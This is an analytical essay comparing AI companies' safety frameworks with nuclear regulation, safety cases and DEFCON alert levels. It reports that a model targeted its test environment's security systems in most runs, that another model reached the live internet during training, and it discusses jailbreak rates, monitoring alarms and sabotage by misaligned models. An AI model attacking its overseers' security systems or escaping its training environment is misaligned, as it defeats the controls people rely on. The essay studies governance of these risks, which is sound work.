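Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk limit can encourage artificially low estimates. Setting one also requires weighing possible deaths against benefits, deciding how much safeguards may cost, and choosing how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. They think governments have the most legitimate claim to make those choices. British nuclear regulators already do so, treating a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.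 Regulators can use their judgement between those figures, an approach that might suit AI better than a single limit.

### What nuclear comparisons are good for

Most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology has little to do with power-station safety. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and sorts them into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Works in the first two areas draw heavily on the atomic bomb and the Cold War.

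Critics of these comparisons point out that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, and built by private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful despite such differences, and sometimes because of them. It can provide concepts, such as deterrence, and lessons from failed policies, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It can also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up their most powerful weapons.

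This argument is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to copy a rule. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly would require much closer similarity. By that standard, AI companies can borrow the NRC's concept of tolerable risk but have no grounds for borrowing its figure of one in a million.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

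All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, which was another of Campos's complaints. Outside pressure on decisions was also weak. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

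Campos helped write both the study and the framework its criteria follow, so the scores apply his argument in more detail but do not test it independently. They also measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. In governance, where AI companies can borrow most easily from older industries, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

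Vague promises also weaken legal enforcement. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is very hard for a company to violate a framework that says only that it "may consider" a pause.

### The safety case

Safety cases developed in industries where following design rules had not prevented serious accidents. After an explosion and fire killed 167 men on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation, explaining why it was safe enough instead of showing only that they had followed the rules.

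*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI company could use a safety case. A safety case has four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which all this holds. A reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and judges whether the argument is convincing. The reviewed case then goes to whoever makes the decision, such as the company's board or a regulator.

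A safety framework covers all of a company's advanced models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. The safety case also has to justify the framework, so a company that showed its model was below a capability threshold would still have to explain why models below that threshold are safe enough.

In their sketch for a current model, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They offer this threshold only as an illustration, and it is extremely strict. Even in the low column of the table above, the risk is ten times higher. In the middle column, the risk would still be 1,000 times too high if safeguards removed 99% of the model's help. The case expires, and the company must write a new one, after a year's worth of expected improvements or after further training that uses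 more than 10% of the original computation.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Once a model has that ability, the company has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make those arguments reliably for much more dangerous systems.

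Anthropic moved towards this method in stages. Version 2.0 of its policy replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case about each threshold. Version 3.0 put more weight on written risk reports, as part of a wider move away from defining levels in advance. The method proved hard to satisfy in the first report, because the biology tests were inconclusive and Anthropic's argument had to rest more on the safeguards.

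OpenAI's experience in September 2026 showed one advantage of writing the assumptions down. After a model reached the live internet, the safety case for its training run no longer held, and OpenAI stopped the run. The company's November account of how it manages frontier risk lists safety cases among its new controls.

Critics of safety cases in other industries warn that they can create false confidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recently completed safety case. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the design flaws that led to the fire. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little evidence to confirm it.

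An AI company faces a similar temptation, because it usually starts writing the argument after spending heavily on the model. It is therefore important to have a reviewer who is free to reject the argument. The FAA can reject a manufacturer's evidence and keep an aircraft on the ground, but OpenAI doesn't need any American agency to accept its safety case before it releases a model.

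## Do AI risk ratings work like military alert levels?

Most AI risk ratings do not work like military alert levels, although the scales look alike. Commanders use DEFCON, the US military's defence readiness condition, to set how prepared their forces should be, and they change it as events unfold. An AI company's rating describes what a model can do, so it normally stays the same until someone tests the model again. Outside events do affect some companies' rules, but often in the opposite direction, so a growing threat that would raise a military alert may let an AI company relax its precautions.

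### Five steps of readiness

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, introduced DEFCON in 1959 so that an order to get ready would mean the same thing in every command. According to The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), the president, the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the combat commanders determine the level. Commands, and even individual bases, can be at different levels at the same time. Lower numbers mean greater readiness, the reverse of biosafety levels.

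| Level | Readiness |
|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal peacetime readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | More intelligence gathering and tighter security |
| DEFCON 3 | Some forces readier than normal; troops return to their units and lose their leave |
| DEFCON 2 | Forces prepared for combat; some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum readiness, for a war that is imminent or has begun |

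In October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, most of the US military went to DEFCON 3. Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, went to DEFCON 2, the only time it is publicly known to have done so. The Soviet Union agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, and the command lowered its alert level in mid-November. The alert had risen because war had become more likely, not because the command's bombs had become more destructive.

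Unlike a military alert level, a biosafety level sets out how to handle a given agent in a given procedure. Ebola virus needs the same laboratory precautions during an epidemic as in a year without cases. Laboratories can also maintain these precautions for decades, whereas a high alert tires crews and interrupts their training. The Joint Chiefs described only DEFCON 5 as a posture that forces could sustain indefinitely.

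AI safeguards include both lasting and temporary measures. Model weights need protection for as long as they exist, so securing them resembles containment. A pause in training is more like a high alert, because a company can rarely sustain one for long and needs to know what would end it.

### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's scale looks the most like an alert system, since it uses words of rising urgency instead of numbers. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scored each model before and after safeguards.

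OpenAI used the second score to decide what it could do next with a model. *Scaling AI Safely*, a review of the early frameworks by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, quotes the two main rules. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Suppose a model scored high because it could help anyone with basic biology training make a weapon. If refusals and filters brought the score down to medium, OpenAI could release the model. If they did not, the company could continue training it but had to keep it in-house.

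This second score resembled an alert level in that it could change while the model stayed the same. If someone published a reliable jailbreak, for example, the safeguards would be less effective and the score should rise.

OpenAI dropped that score in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took effect that April. It also dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no operational part in its work. A model now counts as High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counts as Critical if it could open a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

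OpenAI's ratings now describe capability alone, so safeguards cannot lower them. An internal advisory group separately assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice. OpenAI now rates capabilities in three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research and removed persuasion from the framework.

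The 2025 version still appears to be in force, and no replacement seems to have been published by early December. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance. In August the company promised to "evolve" the framework to cover its new training safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes a framework for those safeguards as still in progress.

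AI risk ratings resemble DEFCON levels, but there is no known evidence that either Anthropic or OpenAI drew on a military scale. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta helped shape its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

### When the outside world changes the rules

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed a model's level to fall if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available. If someone posted a workable recipe for a weapon online, a model that could supply the recipe would add less to the danger, so its level could fall even though the world had become more dangerous. A military commander might raise the alert level in response to the same event.

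Both responses are reasonable, because the commander has to prepare for the total threat, while Anthropic was measuring only its own contribution to it. A low AI safety level therefore does not mean that the world is safe.

Anthropic's refusal to count competitors' models was an exception to this logic. OpenAI gets a similar effect in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot lower the rating. Its cybersecurity ratings are less fixed because they depend on what a model can do to "hardened" targets, which defenders may strengthen further.

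OpenAI lets rivals' releases affect its safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements for that type of capability, but only after rigorously confirming this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. That last condition is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards, so most of the restraint comes from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

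The emergency clause in version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to a military alert. Anthropic could imagine a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions if, for instance, a rogue state's AI work threatened an imminent catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. It would do this only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

Military alerts involve a similar trade-off. Keeping armed bombers in the air makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes accidents more likely. American bombers on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive material. Anthropic would likewise have accepted more risk from its own models to counter someone else's models.

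DEFCON, however, has defined levels, and particular people can order forces to move between them. Anthropic did not specify which restrictions it would loosen, who would declare the emergency or how it would restore the restrictions afterward. Later versions of its policy dealt with competitors in other ways.

AI companies also have alarms that respond to events within minutes, but these are separate from the ratings. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research teams if a model probably violates a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Work can return to normal afterwards without changing the model's rating.

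### What does a Critical rating require?

OpenAI first had to apply its top rating, Critical, in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

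A model meets the cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a web browser and run commands on the host computer. It also used two zero-days in a test based on publicly known flaws.

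The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for the Critical level. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. A commander who orders DEFCON 2 sets existing plans in motion, whereas OpenAI had not yet written the plan for its top rating when it reached it.

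OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. Its two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in had covered some of Astra's training, and on 7 August it stopped all work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter rules. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

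These were substantial sacrifices, but it is unclear whether they amounted to the promised halt. OpenAI set out its new requirements in a series of posts while some development continued.

It cited test results to support the decision to release Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 therefore got past the model's own refusals, leaving classifiers and monitoring to catch it. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems as tempting targets. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

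OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. The company acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A Critical rating therefore did not require OpenAI to keep Astra off the market. The 2023 rules would also have allowed release, but only if OpenAI claimed that its safeguards reduced Astra's cyber risk from critical to medium. The current rules require OpenAI to conclude only that the safeguards are sufficient, so outsiders have no second score to dispute.

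Stronger outside evidence for the rating came on 1 December, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published a test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. The institute's earlier networks had contained a deliberate weak path, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this one had none.

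In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

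The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The test fits the second part of OpenAI's definition well because the models had to find their own way into a hardened network. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but not of what a customer could do with the released versions, because that depends on the safeguards.

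The findings placed no new duty on OpenAI. The company had already given both models its highest rating and released them, and the institute has no power to order a company to withdraw a model.

They also exposed a limit of the scale. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in just over a third of the time its predecessor needed, at about two fifths of the cost, yet both models have the same rating. DEFCON needs no step above 1 because forces at that level are already fully ready, but models can keep improving after they reach Critical. OpenAI would still have to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient for a much more capable model, but the framework has no higher threshold that would prompt stronger safeguards.

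## Why did Anthropic stop defining future safety levels?

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before its models reached the one below, and in February 2026 it replaced the undefined higher levels with a call for strong written arguments that a model is safe. Its two main reasons were that AI capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and that one company could not realistically adopt the safeguards it expected to need at the higher levels while its rivals kept developing AI. The first reason explains why Anthropic dropped the levels, but the second better explains why it also dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

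### From levels to arguments

In version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to have tests for the next level ready in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic would have had to fulfil the old promise at about that time, but this does not prove that the release motivated the change.

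Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* followed on 24 February 2026. In an appendix, the company says it still uses "ASL" for the safeguards on its existing models, but has found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for future ones. For each dangerous ability, Anthropic now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and whom that argument has to cover. The table is based on version 3.4.

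| Ability | Whom the safety argument must cover | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Well-funded teams with skilled staff | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers |
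| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes work | The AI systems themselves | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automating AI research | State-backed users, company insiders and the AI systems | Carry out security research, log all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and attack its own safeguards |

Safeguards still get stronger as the danger rises, but no step now comes with a fixed set of controls. This lets a developer use a safeguard that nobody had thought of when the policy was written. It also makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

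The arguments can be long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims in its case about misaligned models (those with goals or behaviour their developers did not intend). One is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, but says two of the four make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining weak pieces of evidence, like combining layers of protection, helps only if they do not share the same flaw.

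Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without restoring any future levels. It still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Were levels the wrong shape for AI?

A single scale of safety levels works best if a model that needs more protection against one danger also needs more against the others. Anthropic's experience did not fit this well. In 2023, Anthropic would have required the full ASL-3 safeguards for a model that passed half of a list of autonomous tasks. A year later, it decided that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests and faster preparation.

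The security half of ASL-3 also poorly matched the dangers it was meant to address. By May 2025, two thresholds required it, one for weapons and one for automating a junior researcher's work, but Anthropic said that month that neither danger depended mainly on theft. It thought large numbers of would-be attackers were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than by stealing the weights. The research threshold mostly concerned AI systems sabotaging the company from inside.

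Definitions also went out of date quickly after Anthropic dropped the levels. In February 2026, the threshold for new weapons covered models that could help expert-backed teams cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. By late May, it covered models that could replace scarce experts, and the catastrophe only had to be comparable to COVID-19. If Anthropic could not keep one threshold unchanged for three months, it had little chance of writing a complete ASL-5 that would last.

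This is good evidence against fixed levels, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave up binding requirements. The company could have attached a separate set of binding safeguards to each threshold, as it had begun to do in 2024. Version 3.0 kept separate thresholds but turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

### Could one company afford the upper levels?

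Anthropic attributes that change to a collective action problem, in which each company bears the disadvantages of its own caution but the overall danger depends on what all of them do. The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

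Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People inside the company generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

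Anthropic also quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 security was "currently not possible", which is a reason to doubt that any company could have met an ASL-5 standard. But GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level below SL5, so the decision about ASL-4 depended more on cost and time than on feasibility.

The clearest evidence for this explanation is Anthropic's statement that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The company evidently thought it could define the levels but did not expect to be able to meet, on its own, versions that kept to that spirit.

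Anthropic had for some time been making its safeguards depend more on what its competitors did. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Under that clause, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could reduce them if its rivals had weaker ones. GovAI points out that under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with more modest safeguards and adds stronger ones if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

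An appendix on competitors helps separate the two explanations. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic dropped the promise to delay. The appendix doesn't restore the safety levels even when there is no close rival, because they were dropped out of dissatisfaction with fixed lists.

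Version 3.0 is stricter than its predecessor in one respect. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve going ahead if the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of that risk anyway.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Because crossing a threshold triggered burdensome requirements, Anthropic also had a reason to decide that its models had not crossed one. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure himself. A case from February 2026 shows how it could affect a decision. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what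 crossing the threshold would have required.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic had done much of the safety work and given the public a useful report, but it had not settled whether the removed threshold had been crossed.

Anthropic declared that the higher threshold had been met on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

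Under the old policy, such a declaration would have required security that Karnofsky considered nowhere near achievable, but under the new one it leads to research projects, closer monitoring and public reports. The declaration is what one would expect if smaller penalties make a company more candid. But the company might have made it anyway, because a company selling shares faces legal liability if it misleads investors.

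The declaration may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, compared with a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

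### Did Anthropic break a promise?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, argues that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on. Before the policy was rewritten, a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment in bold type. After the rewrite, he said he had meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change. Mowshowitz finds this defence unconvincing and thinks Anthropic benefited from its employees having made the commitment sound firmer.

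Mowshowitz would still rather Anthropic change its commitments openly than quietly break them later, but concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". That goes a little too far, since Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections and publish regular risk reports. But the company can rewrite those promises too, with its board's approval.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubted that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had never thought a pause likely,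 and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They welcomed risk reports that cover models used only inside the company.

Two of their objections directly address the collective-action argument. First, Anthropic could have made easy commitments that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. Second, if only common rules can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for them. It has since done more on the second point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require testing and auditing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and set speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

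Karnofsky's main reply to the critics was that a rigid promise can force a company to do the wrong thing, because nobody can specify in advance when a pause would help. He expected that a pause by Anthropic alone, in the political climate of early 2026, would make the company look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He did not rule out such a pause in future. He also accepted that regulators would conclude from the rewrite that they could not leave safety to the companies, and he thought that conclusion was correct.

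One reader answered that no developer is careful by nature. A company that matches a reckless rival's speed is no longer the careful one, which weakens its reason for staying in the race. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on Anthropic using its position to do things that a less careful leader would not.

Anthropic hopes that public goals will supply some of the pressure that the duty to pause once did. It sets these goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company met its goal of matching its bug bounty programme with internal testing. It had compared an automated system with bounties it ran from April to September. This shows that a non-binding goal can get difficult work done. But Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve, so meeting them does not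 show that they are enough to keep the risk low.

The strongest challenge to the critics came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever made a long pause at a significant cost to itself. As late as October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the company's share-sale documents to mean that it would not slow frontier AI development by itself.

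A pause in releases is much narrower than a pause in training, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The pause is less than a week old, so nobody can say yet whether it will be long or costly. It does show that one company can exercise some restraint despite competition. Since April 2026 the policy has explicitly permitted Anthropic to pause even when no rule requires it, but it does not list safeguards that would let releases resume.

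### The comparison with laboratories

WHO made a similar change in 2020, when it replaced the fixed levels in its laboratory manual with risk assessment. Both WHO and Anthropic had found that a fixed list can lead people to put effort into the wrong protection.

WHO, however, kept a defined top category, "maximum containment measures", which describes a kind of laboratory that engineers had been building for decades. Anthropic, by contrast, removed its upper levels before anyone had worked out what they would require.

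The larger difference is who checks the result. WHO was advising laboratories it did not run, and its new manual left in place national controls such as Canadian licences and American inspections. A laboratory that underestimates its risks can therefore lose permission to work, whereas Anthropic decides for itself whether its safety argument is good enough.

Anthropic has invited more outside scrutiny since it dropped the levels. It gave METR extensive private data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

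Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They are closer to resident inspectors than anything in the 2023 policy, although they are there because the company agreed to have them.

### Which developers still use tiers?

Tiers remain common at other AI companies. OpenAI still rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets Critical Capability Levels and uses RAND's scale to recommend security for them. In their 2025 frameworks, Meta rated risks as moderate, high or critical, and Microsoft used four ratings from low to critical. Amazon instead set a single critical threshold for each type of danger.

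Most of these ratings describe what a model can do or how much risk it poses, so they resemble risk groups more than biosafety levels. The framework most similar to Anthropic's original system is the 2025 one from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. It has four numbered levels of security and four of deployment safeguards.

With a short scale, a company doesn't have to promise to keep defining higher levels, but it still has to work out the safeguards for the top one, as OpenAI found with its Critical rating.
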